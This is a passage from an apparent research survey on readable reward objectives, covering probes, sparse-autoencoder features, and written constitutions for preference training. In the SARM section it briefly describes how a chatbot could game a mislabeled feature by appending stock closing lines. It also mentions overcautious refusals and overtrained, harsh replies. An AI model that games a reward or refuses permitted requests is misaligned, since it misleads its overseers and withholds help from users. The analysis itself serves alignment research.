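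Correctness may be similar. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model with at most 300,000 parameters, trained on a language model's activations as it solved problems. The reward model computes a linear score for each token, or piece of text, and takes a weighted average of the scores, using another small formula to set the weights. When used to choose among several answers to mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, it averaged 57.5% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for the best large reward model tested. But its training labels recorded whether an answer was correct, not whether people liked it.

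### Finding directions that have names

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, try to combine the two kinds of linear score. They start from an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that a frozen language model computes for each option. Someone who makes 20 choices gives far too little information to fit 4,096 weights, since countless combinations would explain the choices perfectly. The method reduces the embedding to 10 or 15 directions that have names:

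1. Sample 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Ask a language model for five reasons to choose each option in a pair.
3. Have the model group the reasons into themes and turn the main ones into dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its two ends, such as "public" and "private" for privacy.
4. Have the model judge which of two options is higher on each dimension, and convert those judgments into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.
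5. Fit a direction in the embedding that predicts the scores for each dimension.

Each person's objective then needs only one weight per dimension. The weights might show that someone values privacy and is indifferent to tradition.

The researchers preregistered two experiments, recording their hypotheses and tests in advance. In one, 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people each made 20 choices between films. Both experiments used ten dimensions. To measure accuracy, they fitted each person's weights to all but one of that person's choices, predicted the remaining choice and repeated this for every choice.

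About a third of the participants in each experiment, 153 and 152 people, only made choices. For them, the named directions predicted choices more accurately than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. These figures use settings that the researchers chose by testing on other participants. With the settings the website used during the experiments, the gains were 7.3 and 4.6 points.

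Random directions are a weak baseline. Ten random directions out of 4,096 capture about 0.2% of the variation between options on average, while the named directions captured about 15%. Principal components, the ten directions along which the options vary most, are a stronger baseline. They have no names and captured roughly twice as much variation as the named directions, yet the named directions predicted choices better for dilemmas and about equally well for films. Using named directions therefore didn't visibly reduce accuracy. But both baselines also had only ten dimensions, so the comparison doesn't measure what the objective lost by ignoring the rest of the embedding.

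The method looks less promising for chatbot replies. Fifteen named dimensions captured only 6.2% of the variation, or 14.4% of what the same number of principal components captured. The dimensions also overlapped, with the other 14 predicting an average of 46% of the variation along each one, so their weights would be hard to interpret separately. Coverage may be low partly because Wojtowicz and colleagues measured variation between options drawn at random from the whole collection. Much of that variation may reflect what the requests were about, which would not help anyone choose between two replies to the same request. However, they did not test how accurately these dimensions predict people's choices.

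A more obvious problem is that the list includes conciseness, structure, clarity, formality and sustainability, but neither accuracy nor safety. An objective limited to these dimensions would probably give a reply a lower conciseness score for including the warning about blood thinners, and might not raise any other score to compensate. Anyone can notice the omission by reading the 15 names, before collecting any preferences.

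### When people prefer a profile that predicts no better

The other participants could also correct the objective. After each choice, the website showed them three possible conclusions about their preferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity" or "You aren't into action intensity". One group could confirm or remove each conclusion, and another could adjust it on a five-step scale.

Wojtowicz and colleagues combined these corrections with the choices by minimising

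misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

Here θ is the person's list of weights, and θ̄ is the list that their corrections imply. The λ term keeps all the weights small. A larger μ makes the objective depend more on the corrections and less on the choices.

The table shows how much the corrections improved on using the named directions alone. Participants also compared the two resulting profiles of their preferences, and a positive rating means they preferred the one that used their corrections.

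| Experiment and group | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference for the corrected profile |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, five-step scale | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Film-goers who confirmed or removed conclusions clearly preferred the corrected profile and rated its predictions as more accurate, although it predicted their choices no better. The accuracy figures come from settings chosen after the experiment, while participants saw profiles based on the original settings. This difference in settings does not explain the mismatch between ratings and measured accuracy, because with the original settings accuracy for this group rose by only 0.1 points.

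People may have recognised statements they had confirmed a few minutes earlier. Whatever the reason, approval was a poor guide to fidelity here. A developer could ask users whether a readable objective described them well, get an enthusiastic yes, and still have an objective that predicted their choices no better.

### Probes as rewards for factual accuracy

The objectives in the examples so far predict preferences. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead used probes to train a language model to hallucinate less, meaning to make fewer false claims. Checking a long answer normally requires a capable model that can search the web. The paper proposed that the language model's activations may already contain information about which claims are doubtful, and that a probe can read it with much less computation.

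They trained four probes on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search:

- One finds the checkable claims in an answer.
- One estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- One estimates whether a retraction properly withdraws the claim.
- One estimates whether a correction replaces the claim with a true one.

When the second probe marks a claim as doubtful, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. The reward is the relevant probe's score for the retraction or correction, multiplied by the model's own ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.

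The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this did not come from the model learning to make fewer false claims:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer made the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolved false claims | 13 |

The system also generated 32 candidate interventions for each doubtful claim and used the probes to choose among them. Training improved the interventions, so it contributed to more than the first row. But the trained model achieved its 31% reduction without corrections placed in its answers, and the original model achieved a comparable reduction with the same monitoring and with corrections placed in its answers. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes while the model was writing.

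The probes extracted information that the model could not express as well in words. When Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma to grade its own interventions from 1 to 10, choosing the best of 256 by those grades worked nearly 15 points worse than choosing by the probes. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. However, Gemini both labeled the data for the probes and graded the final results, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

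These probes use attention, which lets the activations determine how much each part of the text counts towards the score, so they are not strictly linear. The researchers found that a probe's attention often focused on names and the relationships between them. For a failed correction, it focused more on punctuation. Attention shows roughly where in the text a probe gets its information, but not what that information is.

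Each probe's output has a clear name, such as "probability that this claim is false", but the name comes from the training labels. The probe may partly respond to unusual names or confident phrasing, if these often appeared with false claims in its training data. To find out, a developer would have to test it on true claims with unusual names, much as they would test an opaque reward model on the gym request. Even a probe that passes such tests can become less reliable once developers train a model against it.

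## Sparse dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder can turn the unnamed activations a probe uses into features that people can often name, which makes a weighted sum of them readable. Nobody has to think of these features beforehand, unlike the 23 that Sharma and colleagues used.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The input x is a list of numbers that a network has computed from a text, such as its activations at one layer or an embedding. The autoencoder has a dictionary of directions, each a list of the same length as x. It processes every input in three steps:

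1. Encode: measure how strongly x matches each direction.
2. Select: keep the k strongest matches and set the others to zero. The ones it keeps are the active features.
3. Reconstruct: multiply each active direction by the strength of its match and add up the results to get an approximation, x̂.

Training adjusts the dictionary to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small over many inputs, without using preference labels. After training, researchers name a feature by showing a language model some texts that strongly activate the feature and asking what the texts have in common.

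In an invented example, embeddings have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for "more formal", (0, 1) for "longer" and (0.6, 0.8) for "adds a warning". Subtracting the embedding of the bare blood-thinner note from that of the note with the warning gives (1.4, 1.5). The matches with the three directions are 1.4, 1.5 and 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.04. If k is 1, only "adds a warning" stays active, at a strength of 2.04. If the same subtraction for the gym membership gives (1.05, 1.75), again only "adds a warning" stays active, at 2.03.

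Both reconstructions are excellent by squared error, which is about 1% of the input's squared length. But the original numbers distinguished the two requests, and 2.04 and 2.03 hardly do, so a score built on this feature has to be about the same for both warnings.

### Three places where fidelity can be lost

An objective built on sparse features can lose fidelity at three points:

- Reconstruction: the active features leave out part of the input. Training preserves whatever reduces the squared error most, which may not be what people care about.
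- The label: the description of a feature may not match what activates it. The score stays the same, but a reader will misunderstand it.
- The score: a weighted sum values a warning the same in every request unless some feature already takes the request into account.

Reconstruction can lose more than the usual figures suggest. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the reconstruction usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Many papers instead report how much better the reconstruction is than deleting the activations altogether, a baseline so bad that a mediocre dictionary can still get a high score. Dictionaries have improved since 2024, so the estimate may no longer hold, but the problem with the baseline remains.

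### Thirty-two features for each dataset

*What's In My Human Feedback?* applies the method to seven public preference datasets. The researchers computed an embedding for each reply, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset's differences. Every dictionary has 32 features, about four of which are active for a given pair. A feature is positive if the first reply has more of it and negative if the second does. Larger dictionaries, with up to 128 features, did not predict preferences better, and a smaller share of their features were both distinct and well described.

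A logistic regression then predicted the judges' choices from the 32 features. For comparison, the researchers fitted another regression to the full 1,536-number embeddings and fine-tuned an opaque reward model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the AUC for five of the datasets, and its last column gives the features' share-of-signal ratio relative to the reward model.

| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | 32 features | Share of signal |
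|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

(The 67% is the mean of the five shares. Dividing the mean AUCs after subtracting 0.5 would give 65%.)

The features keep 84% of the signal when measured against the embeddings instead of the reward model, so the dictionary itself loses fairly little. About two thirds of the drop from 0.766 to 0.672 occurs in going from the reward model to a regression on the embeddings, before any attempt to make the result readable. The reward model uses the whole conversation and can combine information in complicated ways, while the embeddings in the table cover only the replies and feed a weighted sum.

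In the blood-thinner example, leaving out the request means the regression can use only the replies to determine whether a warning is appropriate. The replies are sometimes enough, because a warning that mentions a clinic reveals the subject. Averaged across datasets, adding the request to the embeddings barely helped. On HH-RLHF, however, adding terms that combine the request with the reply raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. The features do worst on this dataset, and information about the request seems to be part of what they lack.

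The 67% also applies only to requests without objectively correct answers. The researchers removed mathematics, coding and similar questions because correctness might dominate those choices and text embeddings probably don't capture it. That is sensible for studying taste, but it leaves open how much signal 32 features would keep when one reply is right and the other is wrong. Two notes to a clinic could have the same tone, length and format and differ only in the drug dose, and nothing in these results suggests that a feature would capture that difference.

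The regression uses the strengths of the features, not their descriptions, so its AUC doesn't reflect any information lost in the descriptions. The researchers measured that loss separately. GPT-5 wrote several candidate descriptions of each feature, based on pairs that activated it strongly. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and judged which reply in each fitted the description better. For each feature, the researchers kept the description that led to the judgments most correlated with the feature's actual strength. On average, the correlation was 0.33, and 19.6 of 32 features had a description that passed a strict significance test. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because the model could answer only "first", "second" or "neither". Still, 0.33 is low enough that someone who knew only the descriptions would often misjudge which features were active.

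The feature descriptions captured some of the annotators' reasons for their choices. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose a reply, and the autoencoder never used these explanations. A language model matched 60.4% of them to at least one of the four features active for that pair of replies, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

### What reading the features exposed

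Refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), lowering a reply's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points after controlling for length. The researchers found that in pairs that strongly activated this feature, one reply correctly refused a toxic request and the other often produced the unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe reply. Three of the five features with the largest effects were potentially unsafe in this way.

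The researchers then swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs that activated the refusal feature most strongly, and retrained the opaque reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on the other parts, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

Here, lower fidelity to labels can mean higher fidelity to what people intend. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 test pairs, voters preferred a harmful reply to a proper refusal. A model that agrees with the voters on those 20 pairs and on 700 others has an accuracy of 72%. A corrected model that chooses the refusals in those 20 pairs, with its other choices unchanged, has an accuracy of only 70%, but its developers would presumably much rather use it.

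However, "intend" here means what the researchers and the makers of the safety test consider right. LMArena voters might object that some refusals are overcautious, like the refusal to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. Swapping labels wherever a refusal feature is active could also reward such refusals, unless someone checks the pairs, as the researchers did.

The 32-feature score kept 93% of the signal on LMArena, the highest share on any dataset, and it had learned the same dislike of refusals. Its readable form did not prevent this error, but it let people see the preference, decide that it was wrong and find the pairs responsible for it. The final objective was an ordinary opaque reward model trained on better labels.

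In Community Alignment, the features revealed a pattern that could become a spurious term in a reward model. Replies that emphasised environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower. The pairs suggest that this was because sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked. For example, when someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one reply began by recommending thrift shops and rentals. The annotators were probably not hostile to the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model trained on these conversations might penalise sustainability even when a user asks how to reduce their emissions.

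The autoencoder can reveal some of a dataset's omissions before anyone labels the pairs. It learns only how the replies differ, so its features show which preferences the dataset could measure. In PRISM, whose annotators discussed contested topics with 21 different models, replies differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four replies with deliberately diverse values, they differed more in content. If none of the 32 features concerned warnings, a developer could add pairs that differ in their warnings before paying for labels. However, a missing feature doesn't prove that the dataset lacks such pairs, because a difference that appears in one pair in 250 may be too rare for any of the 32 features to capture.

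The features also let developers choose what to adjust for each user. Community Alignment annotators differed most in how much they preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. Most disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Giving each annotator their own weight on that feature, fitted to at most 16 of their conversations, improved the AUC by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but the developer knows that the model has adapted only to the user's formatting preference and not also to their politics.

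### Reward models built on sparse features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* introduces SARM, a reward model with sparse features built into it. The researchers trained an autoencoder on activations from halfway through a Llama 3 network, discarded the layers above that point and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the features. They froze the dictionary of features, then trained the layers beneath it, along with the weights in the sum, on preference pairs. With the 8-billion-parameter network, the dictionary has about 65,000 features, of which 192 are active for each reply.

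SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with nearly twice as many parameters and the same source of preference data, scored 71.8. The readable last step therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy, but it is less clear whether it increased accuracy. The overall score averages six categories, and more than two thirds of SARM's net advantage comes from the category that tests requests with several equally good answers. SARM scored lower on safety, with 91.3 against 94.2. The two models also differ in ways other than the dictionary, including how many layers they use.

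The labels are harder to trust than the benchmark score. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations", and GPT-4o reported that its texts fit the theme with no clear deviations. Yet one of the three example texts is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature responds to closing lines like this, a chatbot trained on SARM could earn reward by adding one to every reply, while a reader of the weights would think SARM was rewarding ethics. Another feature, "Risk-taking and consequences", has the most negative weight among the paper's examples and is active on texts that mention the dangers of illegal acts. The label doesn't show whether a warning about the dangers of stopping a drug would also activate it.

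The researchers also tested whether they could edit the objective. They multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe replies by a constant. Scores for good replies to safety-related requests rose, and the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. But this shift in scores doesn't establish that SARM chose the right reply more often after the edit.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the language model frozen and used dictionaries published by other researchers. They counted how often each feature was active in preferred and in rejected replies, then selected the 128 features most strongly associated with preferred replies and the 128 most strongly associated with rejected ones. The method measures how strongly a reply's activations match the directions of these 256 features, without setting weak matches to zero, and a small neural network computes the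 score from the results.

That last network makes SparseRM much less readable than SARM. It has 512 hidden units and therefore about 130,000 weights, so a feature has no single weight that a person could inspect or change. The researchers also tried giving the same kind of network other inputs. The table shows the accuracy of each version on two safety datasets and one about truthfulness, using a language model with 9 billion parameters:

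| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Matches with the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Matches with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Sparse feature strengths | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The selected directions were almost as accurate as the full activations, but random directions, which have no meaning, came within 3 points of the selected ones. Most of the accuracy therefore doesn't depend on having found interpretable features. Liu and colleagues adopted a version that is about 2 points more accurate but somewhat less readable than the sparse form in the last row, which sets weak matches to zero.

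Liu and colleagues then used SparseRM to filter the training data for a language model. The model scored 79.9 on SafeRLHF and 60.4 on Red-Teaming, compared with 78.7 and 59.3 when an ordinary reward model filtered the data. Each test used 1,000 pairs, so these differences could be due to chance. Two of the other reward models they tested led to slightly better results on Red-Teaming. SparseRM achieved its results with about 1,000 preference pairs and less than 1% of the usual trainable parameters, which fits the theory that a narrow class needs less data.

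Both models remain opaque beneath the features. A person can see that SARM adds points for a feature but can't see why the network activated it. Training the lower layers makes this worse, because they can learn to activate a feature whenever that improves the score, whatever the feature originally stood for. In one test, the researchers replaced SARM's dictionary with a randomly initialized layer of the same size. The model still scored 68.4, so the network can pass much of its information about preferences through features that never had a meaning.

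### Whether the same features recur

If a feature reflects something real in the network, training a new dictionary on the same data should find it again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* with 96 autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. Each had about 16,000 features and used activations from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They counted a feature as recurring if its cosine similarity to a direction in another dictionary was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

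The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable ones mostly responded to superficial patterns. Their automatic descriptions included the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

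Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so they weren't just noise. Only the individual directions within that region changed. Two dictionaries can contain the same information but give a reader different features and weights to inspect, an ambiguity that also affects a probe's weights.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered only if it closely matched a feature in the largest run, both in what activates it and in what it adds to the reconstruction. For one common type of autoencoder on Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, the recovered share was 2% with 5 million activations, 17% with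 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to that of the largest run with far less data.

A dictionary can therefore do well on standard tests even though more data would replace most of its features. Even the best match for a feature in the larger run can be poor. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, a feature for medical words, especially about cancer, was matched with one for mathematical expressions, code and formatting symbols. SARM's researchers trained their dictionary on the last word or punctuation mark of about 50 million text sequences. The networks and autoencoders differ, so the 29% doesn't carry over to SARM, but it is a good reason to retrain the dictionary and check whether "Ethical considerations" reappears before treating it as a fixed part of the objective.

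Small dictionaries might be more stable. *What's In My Human Feedback?* trained two small dictionaries on HH-RLHF from different starting points and found that a typical feature in one had a close counterpart in the other. For example, "refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" matched "refuses to provide harmful, offensive, or policy-violating content". This is a weaker test than comparing directions, because the paper matched features by the wording of their descriptions, and two features with similar descriptions may be active on different pairs.

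### Full explanation and partial tools

Sparse autoencoders grew out of an attempt to explain everything a neural network does, a more ambitious goal than reading preference data. Two of the leading teams have since moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. The team had earlier published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

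A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, and partly because misbehaving models need to be investigated. Some of Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

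A partial tool may be enough to find a fault in a learned objective. The LMArena researchers needed only one good feature and the pairs behind it. Ruling out faults is much harder. On HH-RLHF, the dictionary's 32 features miss 70% of the signal that the reward model uses, so a reader could approve all 32 descriptions and still miss a dangerous preference.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new version of the sparse autoencoder that averages over a whole turn of a conversation, which might suit objectives that score complete replies. Other researchers doubt that a separate dictionary is necessary. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable and that the field misread the early evidence against this. The essay calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026)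 reports supporting experiments in which neurons were sparse and predictable and could be described concisely.

If they are right, developers could build a readable score directly on neurons. There would be no reconstruction error, and the features would not change with the random starting point of a second training run. But someone would still have to describe each neuron correctly.

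## Written principles and constitutions

The wording of written principles is supposed to determine which reply is better, whereas the description of a sparse feature only labels a number that a network computes. Researchers often call a list of such principles a constitution. Its executor, which uses it to judge replies, is usually another language model.

### How a constitution trains a model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a method that replaces human labels about harm with short written principles. Ordinary preference training uses tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody can feasibly summarise their combined effect. The paper used 16 principles for each of two training stages.

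In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to elicit a harmful response, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it. They repeat this four times with randomly drawn principles, and train a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

The second stage produces the learned objective:

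1. The model from the first stage writes two replies to a request.
2. A separate feedback model reads the request, both replies and one randomly drawn principle. One principle asks for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The researchers take the probabilities that the feedback model gives to answering "A" and "B", and rescale them to add up to 1. If it gives 0.3 to A and 0.1 to B, the label is 75% for A.
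4. They train a reward model on 182,831 of these labels about harm, together with 135,296 human labels about helpfulness.
5. They train the model from the first stage to score well on that reward model.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels about harm. It also almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one. The people who produced the earlier harm labels received no such instruction, and their labels probably rewarded evasion.

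After step 4, the objective is an ordinary opaque network, so a person can read the principles but not what the reward model learned from the labels. When Bai and colleagues trained the chatbot for too long, it became overly harsh or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but the researchers knew what to rewrite only because they had seen the chatbot's behaviour.

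The written criticisms in the first stage are also an unreliable record of what was wrong with the original answers. They were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, asking directly for a rewrite without the criticism worked about as well.

Drawing one principle at random for each comparison also makes it harder to change the reward model by editing the constitution. Suppose one of the 16 principles concerns medicines, and a feedback model that reads it gives a probability of 95% to the reply with the warning about blood thinners. The other 15 concern insults, crime and so on, and with those it gives 60%. The average label is then (0.95 + 15 × 0.60)/16, or 62%. If someone reversed the medicine principle, so that the 95% became 5%, the average would fall only to 57%, and the reward model would still learn to prefer the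 warning. Bai and colleagues found that mixing principles made the reward model more robust, but averaging weakens the effect of well-worded principles as well as badly worded ones.

### Extracting a constitution from preferences

*Inverse Constitutional AI* runs the process backwards. It starts from preference pairs and looks for the constitution c that maximises

agreement(original labels, labels that model M gives when it reads c), with at most n principles in c.

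The method searches for such a list in five steps:

1. Generate: a language model sees a pair of texts and the judge's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Cluster: an algorithm groups principles with similar wording.
3. Sample: the method keeps one random principle from each group.
4. Test: a language model decides which text each principle favours in each pair, or that the principle is not relevant. The method compares these votes with the real choices.
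5. Filter: the method drops principles that don't help, or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

The 10% threshold removes principles that would not generalise, such as one about hashtags. It can also remove an accurate principle that matters only in rare cases, such as one about medicines that are dangerous to stop. A developer can lower the threshold, but a rare principle would still rank near the bottom because it gets few correct votes.

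High agreement doesn't prove that the extracted principles explain the data. In one experiment, researchers extracted a constitution from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human choices between replies. GPT-4o matched new labels about as well with this constitution as it did when simply asked to pick the better reply. The model already shared most of the human judges' preferences, so it might not have used the principles at all.

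The researchers therefore also swapped every label, so that the worse reply counted as preferred. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 27% of the swapped labels. With a constitution extracted from swapped pairs, it matched 66%. A judge that always chose the opposite of GPT-4o's usual answer would have matched 73%, so the constitution had reversed most of the model's tendencies. With 324 training pairs instead of 65, the figures were 34% without a constitution and 61% with one.

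But GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than guessing on the swapped labels. Some models from Anthropic's Claude family followed them better, though with some loss of accuracy. The same text can therefore produce a fairly accurate objective or a useless one, depending on which model applies it.

### The same principles under five executors

Clifford and colleagues measured this dependence more widely, distinguishing three roles. A discoverer proposes principles. An annotator applies each principle separately and votes for reply A, reply B or "not applicable". An executor turns the principles or the votes into a verdict. The researchers used three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena) and six language models, and selected 30 principles for each of the 18 combinations.

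They compared five executors. A language model read the whole list and picked a reply. A majority vote counted the annotator's votes. A priority vote followed the applicable principle that was most accurate in training. The other two were a decision tree fitted to the votes and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. The table shows how often each matched people's choices on new pairs, first with principles from the original method and then with refined ones.

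| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model was clearly more accurate than the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues suggest that it could compensate for vague wording, add missing criteria and settle conflicts by its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy came from the model rather than the constitution. The tree may have done worst because small trees favour ranking principles in a fixed order rather than counting them, as the earlier result on tree size implies.

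The refinement tests each candidate principle on up to 100 pairs. It discards candidates that rarely apply or are right less than about 55% of the time, and has a language model rewrite mediocre ones using examples of where they failed. An original principle might favour "more specific hashtags", while a refined one favours the most correct and complete essential information, unless too much detail obscures accuracy. With refined principles, the majority vote was nearly as accurate as the language model, so using an executor that anyone can check need not reduce accuracy much.

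Two executors with similar accuracy can still disagree on many pairs. The language model and the majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of pairs with the original principles and 21.6% with the refined ones. When they disagree, exactly one of them matches the label. With the original principles, their accuracies differed by 3.8 points, so only the language model matched the label on 15.2% of all pairs, and only the vote did on 11.4%. With the refined principles, the language model matched the label in about 52% of their disagreements, so a developer would have little reason to prefer either on accuracy, but the choice would change more than a fifth of the training labels.

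The annotator's votes are unstable too. When two different models agreed that one of the original principles applied to a pair, they favoured the same reply 72.2% of the time. Refining the principles raised this only to 73.0%. One model asked twice gave the same vote 80.5% of the time. So about 20 of the roughly 28 points of disagreement between models would probably occur even with a single model, and the other 8 reflect differences in how models interpret the same wording. A developer can reduce the disagreement within a single model by asking it several times and averaging its votes, but this would not help with the differences in interpretation between models.

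A constitution extracted from data also depends on the model used to extract it. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini led to almost the same accuracy, 65.7% and 66.0%. But DeepSeek's list included understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's included giving practical cashflow advice and not mentioning previous recipe failures. This is the Rashomon effect in lists of sentences instead of trees. Reading only one list would give a misleadingly definite account of what PRISM's participants wanted.

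The text of a constitution therefore doesn't determine the objective by itself. To know what a system is being trained towards, a reader also needs to know which model applies the principles, how it combines them and how often it contradicts itself. Clifford and colleagues recommend evaluating the constitution together with the model that applies it. The evidence is limited because each test set had only 128 to 400 pairs and the six models did not include the strongest of 2026. Stronger models might agree more with one another, but this could be because they share unwritten preferences.

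### What people say they want and what they reward

A constitution can come from what people say they value or, as in the inverse method, from what they choose, and the two can conflict. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares them using the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people first rated how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them, such as being factual or safe. They then held several conversations, each of which began with up to four language models answering the same message, and rated every one of these responses from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses.

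The ratings depended heavily on features the survey had not covered. Among responses to the same message, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with ratings 5.6 points higher, and more lists and headings with ratings 1.9 points higher. Refusals and statements by the model that it was an AI were associated with ratings 2.1 points lower. Cautious phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points), although participants had given the importance of safety an average rating of 80.5 out of 100.

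Counting cautious phrases is a poor way to measure safety because it treats necessary and needless warnings the same. The count had almost no relation to how safe participants found a response, so it is weak evidence that people don't mean what they say about safety.

Chen and colleagues therefore also measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. Stated priorities did matter on this measure. When a participant's relative priority for an attribute and the model's standing on it were each one standard deviation higher, the response gained an extra 0.93 points, compared with 0.08 when the researchers measured attributes from the text. The effect was about zero when they matched priorities with the wrong attributes. Perceptions of different attributes were highly correlated across models, but an effect of 0.29 remained after the researchers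 removed the variation those perceptions shared.

Participants' more concrete statements predicted how much weight they gave length in later ratings, which their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Personal information did little to improve predictions of which response someone would prefer. A model based on everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and the most useful personal information, written feedback from other conversations, added only 0.13 points. The ratings date from late 2023, and participants had a median of six conversations each, so longer histories might help more.

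A constitution can be based on people's choices or on their survey answers. Choices contain details that people don't think to mention, and they force trade-offs that a survey avoids. Survey respondents rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 on average, helpfulness at 89.6 and good writing at 86.8. A constitution based on these answers would list nearly everything as important but give no guidance for when two of these aims conflict.

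A constitution that followed people's choices would adopt the faults in those choices. LMArena's voters preferred harmful answers to proper refusals, so a faithful summary of their choices would include a principle against refusing. Few people would defend that principle if they saw it written down. A large part of the reason for writing principles is to let people notice and reject ones like this.

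It seems best to base a constitution's values on considered statements, and to use choices to find the concrete habits it needs to regulate. Both are necessary. For example, participants perceived longer responses as more factual, and language models used as judges also tend to favour long replies. If a constitution's only instruction is to prefer the more factual reply, the model applying it may therefore still reward length. The constitution's writers would have to learn about this tendency from the ratings and add that length alone is no reason to prefer a reply.

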